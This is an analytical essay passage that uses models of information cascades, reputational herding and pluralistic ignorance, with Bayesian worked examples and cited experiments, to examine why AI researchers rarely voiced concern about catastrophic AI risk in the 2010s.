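At a cost of 5 percent, a given worried researcher almost always stays quiet, but the whole field hardly ever does. If the risk is serious, an average of about 185 researchers take their turns before one speaks. Every worried researcher whose turn comes after that speaks too, because they were evenly balanced between speaking and staying quiet, and the first speaker makes the danger look slightly more likely.

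At the other extreme, a cost above 40 percent silences everyone, but it would also silence a researcher who had no colleagues to watch, so the cost alone explains the silence. Between these extremes, cost and inference from other people's behavior both contribute. At a cost of 30 percent, a worried researcher with no colleagues would speak, yet a field of 1,000 has a 41 percent chance of never producing a speaker. A fairly high cost could therefore combine with a lack of speakers that makes speaking look less worthwhile, but this hybrid explanation abandons the premise that nobody has any reason to hide a signal.

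### What people do in the laboratory

Cavatorta and colleagues tested the theory in an experiment where subjects lost nothing by speaking. The 195 subjects, most of them undergraduates, took part at University College London in groups of 3, 10 or 19. In each round, a computer decided at random whether a project was good or bad. Each subject received a signal that was right 70 percent of the time, and earned £7 for a correct judgment if the computer later picked that round for payment.

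Subjects had to state what they would do for each signal and each possible number of earlier investments before they learned their own signal or their place in the order. Economists call this the strategy method. It shows directly whether a person would ignore a signal, because the experimenters see that person's choice for each signal. It also prevents subjects from guessing their place in the order by watching the clock.

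When no investment was visible, subjects chose not to invest, regardless of their signal, in 51 percent of cases in groups of 10 and 54 percent in groups of 19. The theory predicts that this never happens. Even with a good signal, they invested only 46 percent of the time in groups of 10 and 41 percent in groups of 19, compared with 71 percent in groups of three.

Subjects had better odds in the laboratory than 1.03 or 1.001, which makes indifference a weaker explanation for their failure to invest. Because so many subjects with good signals held back, a lack of investments was weaker bad news than it would have been among perfectly rational players. For a subject who had a good signal and saw no investments, investing would have been the right choice about 62 percent of the time in groups of 10 and 58 percent in groups of 19. Cavatorta and colleagues also fitted a model that allows for more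 errors when their consequences are small. In the two larger groups, subjects still behaved as if a good signal were right only about 55 percent of the time. Earlier cascade experiments had mostly found the opposite bias, with people trusting their own signals too much.

This experiment is the best evidence that people can mistake inaction for a series of deliberate refusals. Nobody in it had a reputation to protect, so the mistake does not depend on fear. A worried researcher who made the same mistake would take her colleagues' silence as a considered judgment and keep quiet when she should have spoken.

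However, the experiment did not produce silent groups. When the project was good, subjects in the larger groups invested about half the time, while the theory predicts more than 80 percent. Misreading silence reduced investment, but at the observed rates, a group of 19 with a good project would still contain at least one investor more than 99.9 percent of the time. The bias might be stronger in a field of thousands, since subjects followed good signals less often in larger groups, but groups of 19 students are too small to show how much stronger.

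### When people know how much time has passed

The theorem depends on nobody knowing their place in line. A researcher who has heard no warnings can always suppose that she is early and that few others have had the chance to give one. That was reasonable for someone who came across the question in its first months, but less so for someone who had worked in the field for ten years.

Herrera and Hörner built a model in which people know how much time has passed. Each person comes across an opportunity to invest at a random moment and decides on the spot. Later arrivals see each investment and its date, but they don't see decisions not to invest. Because everyone knows how often people arrive on average, they can infer that, as time passes, it becomes more likely that some people have had the chance and turned it down. Herrera and Hörner ask how many scientists have dropped a new idea because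 they assumed that others must have thought of it already. An AI researcher who notices a danger might similarly assume that somebody must have looked into it and found nothing.

Cascades of inaction are possible again in this setting. Suppose that one researcher a month, on average, considers whether to speak about AI risk, and that their signals are right 70 percent of the time. Each month without a speaker lowers researchers' estimate of the odds of serious risk by about a third. After a little more than two months, the silence outweighs any one researcher's worrying signal, and from then on nobody speaks. If the risk is serious, there is a 23 percent chance that nobody ever speaks. If one researcher a year considers the question, the same thing happens after a little more than two years.

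The result holds only if signals are bounded, meaning that no single piece of evidence can push a belief arbitrarily close to certainty. Otherwise, someone eventually receives evidence strong enough to outweigh any amount of silence. Hiding refusals can make it more or less likely that nobody in a field ever speaks, depending on how the strength of the evidence varies from person to person.

Herrera and Hörner stress that everyone has to know the arrival rate to interpret the absence of investment. AI researchers knew the date but had no comparable knowledge of how many colleagues had seriously considered catastrophic risk. Ten years of silence could mean that hundreds of people had examined the danger and dismissed it, or that hardly anyone had examined it.

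The same difference explains how a cascade of silence can arise in Chamley and Gale's model of strategic delay, where speaking is also the only visible action. Everyone in the model knows when a round has ended and how many people were present, so a round in which nobody speaks is informative. The cascade explanation can therefore survive the objection that silence is hidden, but only if researchers believed they knew roughly how many of their colleagues had weighed the risk and would have spoken if it worried them. The belief could have been mistaken, and the laboratory results make a mistaken belief plausible. Nobody can infer from the silence itself that researchers held this belief. Establishing that would require evidence of what researchers in the 2010s thought their colleagues had considered.

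### Dismissals are visible

Public dismissals avoid this problem because they show that the speaker has considered the question, as Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars did. If dismissing the danger is the visible action in the model of Guarino and colleagues, a cascade can form on it. In a group of 19, seven dismissals would be enough to make even a worried researcher join in. But this would produce a field full of people playing down the risk in public, and most of the people whose behavior needs explaining said nothing about it.

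Dismissals could also lead to silence directly. Suppose Carol has worrying evidence, but two people whose judgment she considers as good as her own have publicly dismissed the danger, each based on separate evidence. Her estimate of the probability of serious risk drops to 30 percent, just as it did when she knew Ann and Bob had chosen silence. She concludes there is probably nothing to warn about and says nothing. Dan reads the same two dismissals and also says nothing, and neither of them needs to know why anyone else is quiet.

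Such a cascade would be easier to check because it would depend on a few identifiable statements. As in the fixed queue, one public warning from someone equally respected would break it. Some eminent researchers did issue warnings during the 2010s. For this version to explain the silence, dismissals must have outnumbered warnings by at least two among the people whose judgment a typical researcher trusted. Counting dated public statements could show whether they did.

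## Whether evidence about AI risk behaves like a private signal

In the worked example, each researcher has a single private yes-or-no signal, and everyone knows that each signal is right 70 percent of the time. An AI researcher in 2015, by contrast, had read many of the same papers as her colleagues, found some arguments much more convincing than others, and had little idea how carefully anyone else had thought about the danger. She could also have given a percentage instead of a yes or no.

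All of these differences count against the cascade explanation. Shared evidence is the strongest objection, because researchers who share evidence can learn much less from each other's silence.

### Evidence of varying strength

After Ann and Bob stay silent, the odds are 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1, that the risk is not serious. Carol should speak only if her evidence has a likelihood ratio above 5.4. This ratio is how many times more likely she would be to come across the evidence if the risk were serious than if it were not. Evidence that is right 70 percent of the time has a ratio of only 2.3. At 85 percent the ratio is 5.7, which is just enough. How long a silence can last therefore depends on the strongest evidence anyone might have.

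If evidence comes in a limited number of strengths, the original result still holds. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that a cascade always forms when there are finitely many possible signals, because the social belief eventually outweighs the strongest of them.

Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, studied a more general model in which evidence can vary continuously. The outcome depends on whether signals are bounded, as in the worked example, or unbounded, so that some can push a belief arbitrarily close to certainty.

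In one of their bounded examples, each researcher's evidence is a number s between 0 and 1. If the risk is not serious, all values are equally likely. If it is serious, s has density 1/2 + s, so higher values are more likely. The likelihood ratio of s is therefore also 1/2 + s. Even the most worrying evidence has a ratio of 1.5, which would raise a researcher's probability that the risk is serious from 50 to 60 percent.

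Let r be the odds of serious risk implied by what earlier researchers did, starting at 1. A researcher speaks if r × (1/2 + s) is greater than 1. By Bayes' rule, each further silence changes the odds from r to r/4 + 1/2, so they fall from 1 to 0.75, then 0.69, then 0.67, and approach 2/3 without ever reaching it. If they did reach 2/3, no researcher's evidence could justify speaking. Because they stay above it, extremely worrying evidence still can, but such evidence becomes about four times rarer with each silence.

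This is a limit cascade, in which people herd, possibly on the wrong choice, although nobody ever completely ignores their own evidence. If the risk is serious, there is a 26 percent chance that nobody ever speaks and a 50 percent chance that the field eventually settles into silence.

Unbounded signals change the outcome. Ban and Koren (2020), in *A Practical Approach to Social Learning*, consider a case in which each person's evidence is right anywhere from 50 to 100 percent of the time, with all accuracies equally common. People know the accuracy of their own evidence but not of anyone else's. The table compares this case with the bounded example, assuming the risk is serious and nobody has spoken yet.

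| Silent so far | Bounded: social belief in serious risk | Bounded: chance that the next person speaks | Unbounded: social belief in serious risk | Unbounded: chance that the next person speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 43% | 24% | 25% | 44% |
| 2 | 41% | 7% | 17% | 31% |
| 4 | 40% | 0.4% | 10% | 19% |
| 8 | 40% | 0.002% | 6% | 11% |

In the unbounded case, the chance that the first n researchers all stay silent is about 1/(πn), or 0.03 percent for a field of 1,000. Smith and Sørensen proved that, in general, a group with unbounded signals eventually learns the truth, so mistaken herds can form only if signals are bounded.

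Probably nobody in the 2010s had nearly conclusive evidence about machines that had not been built, so bounded signals seem the better description. The choice between bounded and unbounded signals also matters less than the theorem implies, because, as Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, no data could distinguish a field in which very strong signals are extremely rare from one in which they do not exist.

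Learning can also be so slow that it looks like a cascade. In Ban and Koren's unbounded case, the chance of continued silence shrinks so slowly that the average wait for a first speaker in an endless queue is infinite. For evidence that follows a bell curve, *The speed of sequential asymptotic learning* (2017) shows that the weight of evidence in people's actions, measured as the logarithm of the odds, grows only as the square root of log t, where t is the number of people who have acted. Going from a thousand people to a million multiplies that weight by about 1.4, whereas it would grow a thousandfold if people could see one another's signals.

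The risk may also have more than two possible levels, such as negligible, moderate and extreme, and a researcher might have strong evidence against "negligible" without knowing which of the others is true. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021) shows that, with several possibilities, a group can learn the right answer if one person's evidence can displace any wrong choice, even when no one person could identify the right one. Ending a mistaken silence therefore requires somebody to have very strong evidence that the calm is unjustified, but not conclusive evidence of catastrophe.

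If evidence varies in strength, a person who speaks after a long silence must have unusually strong evidence, and everyone else can infer this. In the bounded example, one speaker brings the social belief from 40 percent back to almost exactly 50. In the unbounded case, a speaker after eight silences raises it from 6 percent to 67. This is awkward for the cascade explanation, because several eminent researchers gave public warnings in the 2010s and most of the field stayed quiet. Either their colleagues did not think the warnings rested on strong evidence, or something besides inference kept those colleagues silent.

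### Shared evidence and separate judgments

Even when signals vary in strength, Carol can learn something from Ann's silence. She can learn much less from it if they have both read the same papers.

Suppose all researchers have read the same papers, started with the same prior, and drawn the same conclusion. Awaya and Krishna (2025) observe in *Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs* that people with a common prior who see only public signals hold identical beliefs, and all of them know it. Under these assumptions, the gap between what researchers tell surveys and what they say in public could not arise. If the papers were reassuring, for example, everyone would be silent but also privately calm.

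In practice, people's evidence overlaps only partly. *Social Learning with Correlated Information* (Awaya and Krishna, 2026) models this overlap. Each person receives the same signal as the previous person with some fixed probability, as if both had used a common source, and otherwise receives a new one. In this model, herds still always form, and some of them are wrong.

However, overlap in researchers' evidence can delay herds. Suppose researchers start out 55 percent confident that the risk is serious and each have a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. If the signals are independent, a researcher will ignore worrying evidence after two predecessors stay silent. If nine in ten researchers share a source with the person before them, it takes six silent predecessors. More people can then reveal fresh evidence before a herd forms, so greater overlap sometimes makes a mistaken herd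 less likely, as Awaya and Krishna found.

The best defense of the cascade explanation is that researchers can share papers without sharing judgments. Someone who spends a month thinking about an argument forms an opinion of it that nobody else can see, and that opinion can serve as a private signal. Suppose the published evidence points to the truth 90 percent of the time and each researcher interprets it correctly 75 percent of the time. Each researcher is then right 70 percent of the time, as in the original example, and a cascade still begins once two in a row agree.

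But a cascade loses much less accuracy in this case. In the original example, pooling everyone's signals would have raised accuracy from 84 percent to almost 100. Here a cascade is right 82 percent of the time, and pooling every opinion in the field could raise that to at most 90 percent, because rereading the papers cannot correct their flaws. The interpretations must also be independent, and researchers with the same training may make the same mistakes, which would leave even less private information to lose.

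People also start with different estimates of the risk. If Ann initially puts the chance of serious risk at 10 percent, evidence that is right 70 percent of the time can raise her estimate only to 21 percent, so she will stay silent whichever way it points. Her silence is therefore no evidence about the risk, and colleagues who don't know that she would have stayed silent either way will give it too much weight.

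Differences in what people want can have similar effects. Smith and Sørensen found that when preferences differ, a group may never settle on one choice. Beliefs can reach a point where past choices no longer help anyone decide, and people with the same preferences keep splitting between the two options forever. A permanent mix of vocal and silent researchers is therefore possible even if they all reason perfectly, but this model does not explain why a large majority would be silent.

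Something like a cascade could still occur if people mistake shared evidence for independent evidence. Mudekereza (2025) studies people who learn from their peers' actions but overlook the correlation between them. They become too sure of their conclusions, which produces polarization and information cascades. If ten researchers are calm because they all read the same reassuring article, their silence counts as one signal and implies odds of 7 to 3 against serious risk. An observer who thinks the ten investigated separately will calculate odds of about 4,800 to 1. This could plausibly explain how a small body of published opinion quiets a large field, but it relies on double counting, which the simple model rules out.

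Staff at AI companies are the clearest example of people with private evidence about AI risk. They may see how unreleased models behave in tests, how quickly results are improving, and whether managers take warnings seriously, so outsiders have good reason to care what they do. But colleagues who see the same test results share one signal, so the silence of five hundred employees may reflect only a few separate pieces of evidence. Inside information is also more useful for judging what current models do than whether much more capable systems would stay under human control, which depends partly on arguments that anyone can read. In the 2010s, when existing systems were far weaker, assessments of the risk relied mostly on these arguments.

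The objection that most evidence about AI risk is public narrows the cascade explanation more than any other objection to private signals. A cascade among AI researchers would have suppressed their separate judgments about that evidence, along with some inside knowledge at a few companies. Showing that this happened would require evidence that researchers had first formed independent opinions.

### Not knowing how well informed others are

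A researcher who does not know how well informed her colleagues are could discount their silence or become more reluctant to go against it.

Chen (2026), in *Sequential Learning under Informational Ambiguity*, shows how uncertainty about the accuracy of other people's signals can increase conformity. The people in his model are averse to ambiguity. They do not assign probabilities to how accurate others' signals might be, and they choose the action whose worst case is least bad.

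Suppose Bob has worrying evidence that is right 90 percent of the time, and Ann has stayed silent. He knows only that her evidence is right between 50 and 99 percent of the time. If he speaks, the worst case is that Ann was very well informed, which would leave an 8 percent chance that speaking is correct. If he stays silent, the worst case is that her evidence was worthless, which would leave a 10 percent chance that silence is correct. Bob chooses the option with the better worst case, so he stays silent. If he had instead considered every accuracy in that range equally likely, he would have put the chance of serious risk at about 75 percent and spoken.

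A longer herd strengthens the effect because, as Chen explains, the worst case for breaking a herd gets worse as more people join it, since all of them might have been well informed. The worst case for following the herd stays the same, because a follower can lose at most the benefit of one signal. With enough ambiguity, cascades are virtually certain whatever the signals are like. Even a little ambiguity can produce mistaken herds when signals are unbounded, so Chen's result removes the main theoretical reason to expect people to avoid cascades.

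The result applies to AI researchers only if they took seriously the possibility that their colleagues were extremely well informed. If people instead underestimate their predecessors' knowledge badly enough, they keep breaking away and the group never settles, as Chen shows in a supplement to the paper. A researcher who suspected that most of her colleagues had barely thought about catastrophic risk would be closer to this second case. Some laboratory evidence also counts against strong deference to sources of unknown quality. *Learning about informativeness* (Huang, 2024) cites an experiment by Liang in which people reacted too little to reports whose accuracy was uncertain.

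The relative harm of the two mistakes matters even more. Bob's calculation treats a false alarm and a missed catastrophe as equally bad. Suppose a researcher's evidence is right 70 percent of the time, and she considers mistaken silence one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. At worst, silence then carries a 70 percent chance of a loss of 1.5, an expected loss of 1.05. Speaking can never be worse than a certain loss of 1, so she should speak however many people have stayed silent.

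In a related result from Chen's supplement, people have several actions to choose from, and when ambiguity is large enough, everyone ends up choosing the safest one, meaning the one with the best worst case. That may well be sounding the alarm if researchers are thinking about humanity's survival, but it may be saying nothing if they are thinking about their own careers. Ambiguity aversion therefore supports a cascade of silence only with an added assumption about which mistake researchers feared more. The result also depends on how people cope with ambiguity. If they can hedge by choosing at random, about half end up taking each action.

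Huang considers a different kind of doubt, in which people wonder whether anyone's evidence is informative at all. If they start out thinking both answers are equally likely, they might as well act on their evidence, because they lose nothing if it is worthless. But if they lean even slightly toward one answer, they will default to it once they are sufficiently convinced that the evidence is worthless, and stop responding to their own signals.

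For example, suppose a researcher starts out 45 percent confident that the risk is serious. She then finds worrying evidence that is either right 70 percent of the time or just noise. If she has no one else to observe, she should speak only if she thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that the evidence is informative. This may describe the 2010s better than Chen's model. Many researchers could reasonably have doubted that arguments about hypothetical machines were evidence of anything, and years of disagreement among experts might have added to that doubt.

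The resulting silence technically fits the definition of a cascade, because people behave the same way whatever their evidence. But Carol stays silent because she infers from Ann's and Bob's silence that they knew something, whereas researchers in Huang's version stay silent because they think nobody knows anything. A survey could distinguish the two explanations by asking researchers how much they think their colleagues know.

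### Statements that come in degrees

A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 2 percent or 40 percent, and that estimate reveals far more than her choice to speak or stay silent.

Suppose everyone in the worked example publishes an honest probability that the risk is serious. Ann has reassuring evidence and publishes 30 percent. Bob also has reassuring evidence and publishes 16 percent. Carol publishes 30 percent if her evidence is worrying and 7 percent if it is reassuring. She would have stayed silent either way under the original rules, but now Dan can tell which signal she had. No cascade forms, and later researchers eventually become almost certain of the truth. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a general result that if even a small change in belief changes what a person does, other people can recover that person's evidence and learning continues.

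Published numbers would therefore break a cascade only if people used the whole scale. Bikhchandani and colleagues give an example in which the scale stops at 75 percent. Everyone with a higher belief chooses 75, so once the social belief is high enough, nobody's choice reveals anything and a cascade can form. Something similar would happen if researchers thought that respectable estimates had to stay below 10 percent, or if everyone with modest concerns rounded to 5 percent.

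Adding a few more options does not always help. An appealing middle option can start a cascade sooner, because people settle on it before they have revealed much. A statement that AI "raises important questions" could be such an option, since almost anyone could sign it, whatever they privately believed.

Audiences may reduce a graded statement to a simple label, which is the most direct reply to the objection. If journalists and colleagues remember only whether a speaker was alarmed, and count anything below 50 percent as not alarmed, they will not distinguish Carol's 30 percent from her 7 percent. The original model then applies to people who hear only the label. Labels can also exaggerate alarm, since a researcher who gives a 5 percent chance of human extinction might strike one listener as calm and another as an alarmist.

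This reply works better for the general public than for AI researchers, who can read a colleague's exact words and are used to thinking in probabilities. Researchers also had figures for the whole field, such as the 5 percent median that Grace quoted in 2021. For anyone who knew it, that figure was much better evidence of what other researchers believed than their silence was.

A wide choice of statements doesn't help others learn if the people with worrying evidence say nothing. Similarly, in Chu's (2024) model of financial trading, informed traders stop trading and social learning ends when ambiguity is high enough, even though traders can choose from a continuous range of actions. But in the original cascade model, a worried researcher has no reason to withhold her estimate of the risk. Publishing an honest estimate of 30 percent would not disadvantage her or require her to claim that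 the risk is more likely than not. If researchers kept such estimates private, some disadvantage to revealing them is a more natural explanation than a cascade.

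## Whether concern for reputation repairs the model

In the simple model, Carol stays silent in public but has no reason to hide her evidence from colleagues. If Dan asked her about it privately, she would tell him that it pointed to serious risk. If his own evidence did too, their two worrying signals would cancel the two reassuring ones he had inferred from Ann and Bob. He would then speak under the tie rule, which would end the cascade.

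A defender of the cascade explanation can answer that Carol has no reason to volunteer her evidence either. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that people in these models choose for their own purposes, without trying to help those who come later. That could explain some reticence, but hardly a decade of it in a profession whose members constantly discuss their work with each other.

If worried researchers kept quiet even among close colleagues, concern for reputation is an obvious possible cause. In models of reputational herding, people copy others to be judged competent, even against their own evidence. In related models, people withhold honest advice for fear of seeming biased.

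### Copying in order to look competent

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, asked why managers mimic one another's investments and ignore what they privately know. In their model, some managers are able and others are not, and nobody, including the managers, knows which. One manager decides whether to invest, and a second sees that decision before making her own. After the investment's true value becomes public, employers judge each manager's ability from the two decisions and the outcome, and the managers care only about that judgment.

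Scharfstein and Stein also assume that able managers tend to receive the same evidence. Moreno de Barreda (2011) writes in *Reputational Herding* that able managers see a piece of the same truth, while less able managers see unrelated noise.

Suppose Ann and Bob take the managers' places. Half of all researchers are able and have evidence that is right 90 percent of the time, while the other half have evidence that is right 50 percent of the time. The evidence of a researcher picked at random is then right 70 percent of the time, as in the original example. Assume also that two able researchers always receive the same evidence, and that the risk is equally likely to be serious or not.

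If Ann acts on her evidence and is right, evaluators raise their estimate of the probability that she is able from 50 to 64 percent. If she is wrong, they lower it to 17 percent. She expects their estimate to average 50 percent if she follows her evidence and 31 percent if she goes against it, so she follows it. Bob can therefore infer from her silence that her evidence was reassuring.

Bob's evidence is worrying and cancels Ann's, so he thinks serious risk is as likely as not. The table shows the probability that evaluators will assign to his being able, if they assume he acts on his own evidence.

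| What turns out to be true | Bob stays silent, like Ann | Bob speaks |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is not serious | 66% | 7% |
| The risk is serious | 33% | 60% |
| Bob's expected average | 50% | 33% |

Bob does better by copying Ann. Two able people would have agreed, so agreement is a sign of ability. A mistake also looks less like incompetence when it is shared, because it might just be bad luck. Evaluators who understand his incentives will realize that he would have copied Ann whatever his evidence was, so his silence leaves their estimate of his ability at 50 percent, which is still better than the 33 percent he could expect from speaking.

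Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding depended on this correlation. With independent evidence, Bob would expect about 40 percent from either choice and might as well be honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that in this setting Bob is indifferent only because researchers start from exactly even odds. If they start 55 percent confident that the risk is not serious, Bob expects 43 percent from silence and 38 percent from speaking, so he copies Ann even though their evidence is independent. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that such herding is certain to occur in a long enough line.

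They also found an exception for people who have good private information about their own ability. In the example with correlated evidence, Bob can risk contradicting Ann if he privately knows there is more than a two-thirds chance that he is able. This might help explain why some eminent researchers spoke up in the 2010s while most of their colleagues did not, although eminence is not the same as private knowledge of one's ability.

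### Keeping quiet in order to look unbiased

A researcher may be confident that nobody will think her incompetent and still worry about being taken for an alarmist. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models this kind of fear. In its opening example, a social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, a policy maker will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her future advice, so she may recommend a policy she believes is mistaken.

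The model has one decision maker and one adviser, who is either unbiased and shares the decision maker's goals, or biased toward one particular answer. Suppose a listener thinks an AI researcher is 80 percent likely to be unbiased, and that her evidence is right 70 percent of the time. Suppose also that unbiased researchers report their evidence honestly, while biased ones always warn of serious risk. If she warns of serious risk and turns out to be wrong, the listener's confidence that she is unbiased falls to 55 percent. Even if she turns out to be right, that confidence falls to 74 percent, because a biased researcher would have given the same warning. If she plays down the risk, it rises to 100 percent.

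She need not be vain or ambitious to care about this. In Morris's model the unbiased adviser may want only to be believed on later questions. When those questions matter enough to her, her advice on the current one conveys nothing in equilibrium, and even sincere reassurance loses its value. The loss can also feed on itself. If the truth never comes out, a warning in the example leaves the listener 67 percent confident that the researcher is unbiased. If half of the unbiased researchers with worrying evidence start holding back, a larger share of warnings comes from biased ones and the figure falls to 50 percent. (Biased advisers also adjust their behavior in Morris's full model.)

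Concern for reputation can explain silence about AI risk only if listeners suspected that people who gave warnings were biased toward alarm. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records one such suspicion, that talk of existential risk serves technology companies by giving their executives influence over regulation and drawing attention away from copyright and surveillance. But it dates from the year when much of the silence ended. It also describes a widespread tendency to see pessimists as intelligent and optimists as naive, which would improve the reputation of someone who gave a warning.

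*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) is closer to the period in question. It mentions suggestions that raising the subject could jeopardize research funding and invite regulation, and a general concern for the field's reputation. These are reasons to avoid harming the field, rather than fears of personally seeming biased. The paper also reports a common argument that many AI safety researchers do not write code and are therefore unqualified to judge the risk. This is a doubt about competence, which fits Scharfstein and Stein's model better than Morris's.

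Morris's result also depends on everyone suspecting bias in the same direction. If listeners are equally wary of alarmists and of people with a stake in playing down the risk, an unbiased adviser who can only say yes or no can be honest without harming their reputation. With a wider range of possible statements, Morris expects advisers to cluster in the middle. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) shows that concern for reputation can even lead unbiased experts to take the unpopular side deliberately. Concern for reputation can therefore encourage warnings as well as silence, depending on whom the audience distrusts.

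### When the truth arrives too late

Models of reputation for competence end with evaluators learning the truth. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of this literature, describes an evaluator who revises the experts' reputations once the facts are public. The facts about catastrophic AI risk may never become public during anyone's career. A catastrophe could leave nobody to credit those who warned of it. If none occurs, a researcher who put the chance at 10 percent has not been proved wrong.

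Precautions make a warning even harder to judge. Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation without a Control Group*, study an adviser who warns that a task will be difficult. A worker who takes the warning seriously chooses an expensive method that succeeds whether or not the task is difficult, so success does not reveal whether the expense was necessary. In the equilibrium they construct, the adviser benefits from this. After a good result, she withholds the next project, which stops practical knowledge from passing between workers. Without that knowledge, the cheap method costs the next worker too much to use, and the adviser can warn again without the warning being clearly tested. If AI companies heeded a warning and avoided disaster, it would likewise be unclear whether the warning had been right.

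The fear of being proved wrong explains less of the silence about AI risk than it seems to. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), recommending the safe option produces no informative outcome and leaves an expert's reputation unchanged, while a risky recommendation can visibly succeed or fail. If she loses twice as much from failure as she gains from success, she recommends the risky option only when she is more than two-thirds confident in it. Under certain conditions this threshold rises with her reputation, because eminent experts have more to lose from a visible failure. *Endogenous Vindication* (2025), by the same two economists, shows that an expert who dislikes uncertainty about future income may permanently withhold advice to avoid being evaluated.

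Both of these motives depend on there being an outcome to judge the expert by. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, the expert is indifferent between making a risky recommendation and not making it if it has no chance of being carried out, and so of being tested. An AI researcher whose warning nobody can check during her career is in much the same position. If she gives a date, however, it may pass without a disaster and prove her wrong, and if the disaster does happen, there might be nobody left to credit her. Fear of being proved wrong is therefore a reason to avoid predicting catastrophe by 2030, but a much weaker reason to avoid calling the risk serious.

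*Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) notes that an expert may shade a report toward the listener's prior belief in case the report turns out to be wrong. If the truth never comes out, evaluators can judge the report only against that prior belief. Suppose a hiring committee thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is serious, and that half of all researchers are able, as before. It will think a researcher who warns is 26 percent likely to be able, and one who says the risk is small is 62 percent likely to be. However strong her evidence, the researcher who warns cannot recover her reputation by being right, because the committee is judging competence by agreement with the prevailing view rather than by accuracy.

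By the same calculation, a committee that considers serious risk more likely than not will reward warnings, so a researcher applying to an AI safety organization would face the opposite incentive from one applying to a skeptical computer science department. Evaluators in the 2010s also had little specialist work to compare with a researcher's own. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reported that its authors still knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length.

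The median estimate in surveys was 5 percent, so a researcher who publicly gave that figure was agreeing with the prevailing view, and evaluators who knew that view had no reason to think her incompetent. Concern for looking competent can explain the silence of researchers who were much more worried than their evaluators. Explaining why people near the median also said so little requires a further assumption, such as that they misjudged what their peers thought, or that expressing alarm drew disapproval regardless of what it implied about competence.

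### What the silent person believes

Carol's evidence is worrying, but she thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the silent majority is right. She would give the same answer in an anonymous survey. If further private evidence raised her estimate of serious risk above 50 percent, she would speak.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, Bob may keep quiet while privately disagreeing. If he finds more worrying evidence that the evaluators don't know about, then with the reputations in the table he will still copy Ann until he thinks serious risk is more than 69 percent likely. If the truth will never come out and the evaluators are skeptical, he may stay silent even when he is certain. An anonymous survey could reveal a worry that he would not express under his own name.

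A gap between anonymous and public statements would therefore be evidence against a cascade and for some deterrent to speaking, though fear for one's reputation is only one such deterrent. The absence of a gap would be harder to interpret. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version with independent evidence, Bob copies Ann because he thinks she is probably right and wants evaluators to see him on the side that turns out to be right. He believes and chooses the same thing as Carol, so only his motive distinguishes him from someone in a cascade.

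Another test is whether researchers speak more freely among trusted colleagues, as they should if they fear outside evaluators. *Learning from Experts* describes a result by Visser and Swank in which concern for reputation leads committees to present a united front to outsiders. But researchers may keep quiet among colleagues too if those colleagues also referee their papers and decide on their promotions. Direct evidence on this was still scarce in 2026. In an April forum post about a "Prestige Tax", James-Hartree (2026) asked junior staff at AI safety organizations to complete a survey on what they withheld from senior colleagues, but had no results to report. Even reliable results would describe organizations devoted to AI risk, where the pressures may differ from those in an ordinary university department in 2015.

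### Whether the earlier objections still apply

Scharfstein and Stein's model still needs a sequence, because one person cannot copy another who has not yet chosen. Morris's adviser has no predecessors to copy, and a researcher who tailors her statements to a skeptical hiring committee does not need any. A whole field can fall silent for this reason even if everyone decides at the same time.

The ambiguity of silence also weakens the copying explanation. If nobody can tell whether Ann ever considered the risk, evaluators have little reason to see Bob's silence as agreement with her. But the ambiguity helps someone who only wants to avoid looking incompetent or biased, because evaluators who cannot tell whether she has thought about the subject will not hold her silence against her. She gives up the credit for reassuring people but avoids the penalty for warning them.

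Shared evidence makes a cascade less plausible, but it can strengthen reputational herding. When able people tend to see the same evidence, a lone dissenter looks less able. In one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, a person with conclusive evidence that her predecessor was wrong still copies him if he is well regarded and able people are only slightly more likely than others to have such evidence. Very strong private signals prevent mistaken herds in the cascade model, but not here. But evaluators can judge a researcher's argument directly if all the evidence is public and they have studied it themselves. Morris likewise limits his result to evidence that an adviser cannot prove she has. Personal judgments about future machines meet that condition better than test results that a company could publish.

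Concern for reputation also helps explain why researchers might not publish honest percentages, which would have prevented a cascade. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) finds that experts who want to seem well informed typically do not want to report exactly what they know, and can credibly convey only part of it. In the model of *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002), an expert free to say anything sends at most two distinct messages, so listeners can learn which way her evidence points but not how strong it is. From a researcher's "30 percent," they would then learn at most whether she is worried.

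## Pluralistic ignorance as an alternative

A researcher whose estimate of AI risk matches the median has little to fear from evaluators who know the median, but she may still keep quiet if she thinks her worry is unusual. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold a view and wrongly think that most others do not. Here, the view would be that severe risk from AI is a serious concern. If people dislike standing alone, they stay silent, and their silence seems to confirm that few others share the view.

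In pluralistic ignorance, people hold a mistaken second-order belief, meaning a belief about what others believe. Someone in this position still thinks the risk is serious but wrongly assumes her colleagues don't. In the cascade, Carol privately thinks the risk is probably not serious after watching Ann and Bob stay silent, and she is right that her colleagues think so too. A cascade also requires people to choose in some order, whereas people in a field can misjudge each other's opinions even if they all decide at once.

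### Two silent departments

Suppose two departments have 100 researchers each, and the risk is serious. In each department, 70 people have worrying evidence with the usual 70 percent accuracy, but nobody speaks up.

In the copying department, researchers chose one at a time under the rules of the worked example. The first two had reassuring evidence and stayed silent, and everyone else copied them. Nobody now puts the chance of serious risk above 30 percent.

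In the guessing department, all 100 people decide whether to speak on the same morning, without seeing what anyone else does. The 70 with worrying evidence each put the chance of serious risk at 70 percent. They would speak if they thought at least half the department agreed, but each guesses that only 20 people do.

| | Copying department | Guessing department |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with worrying evidence | 70 | 70 |
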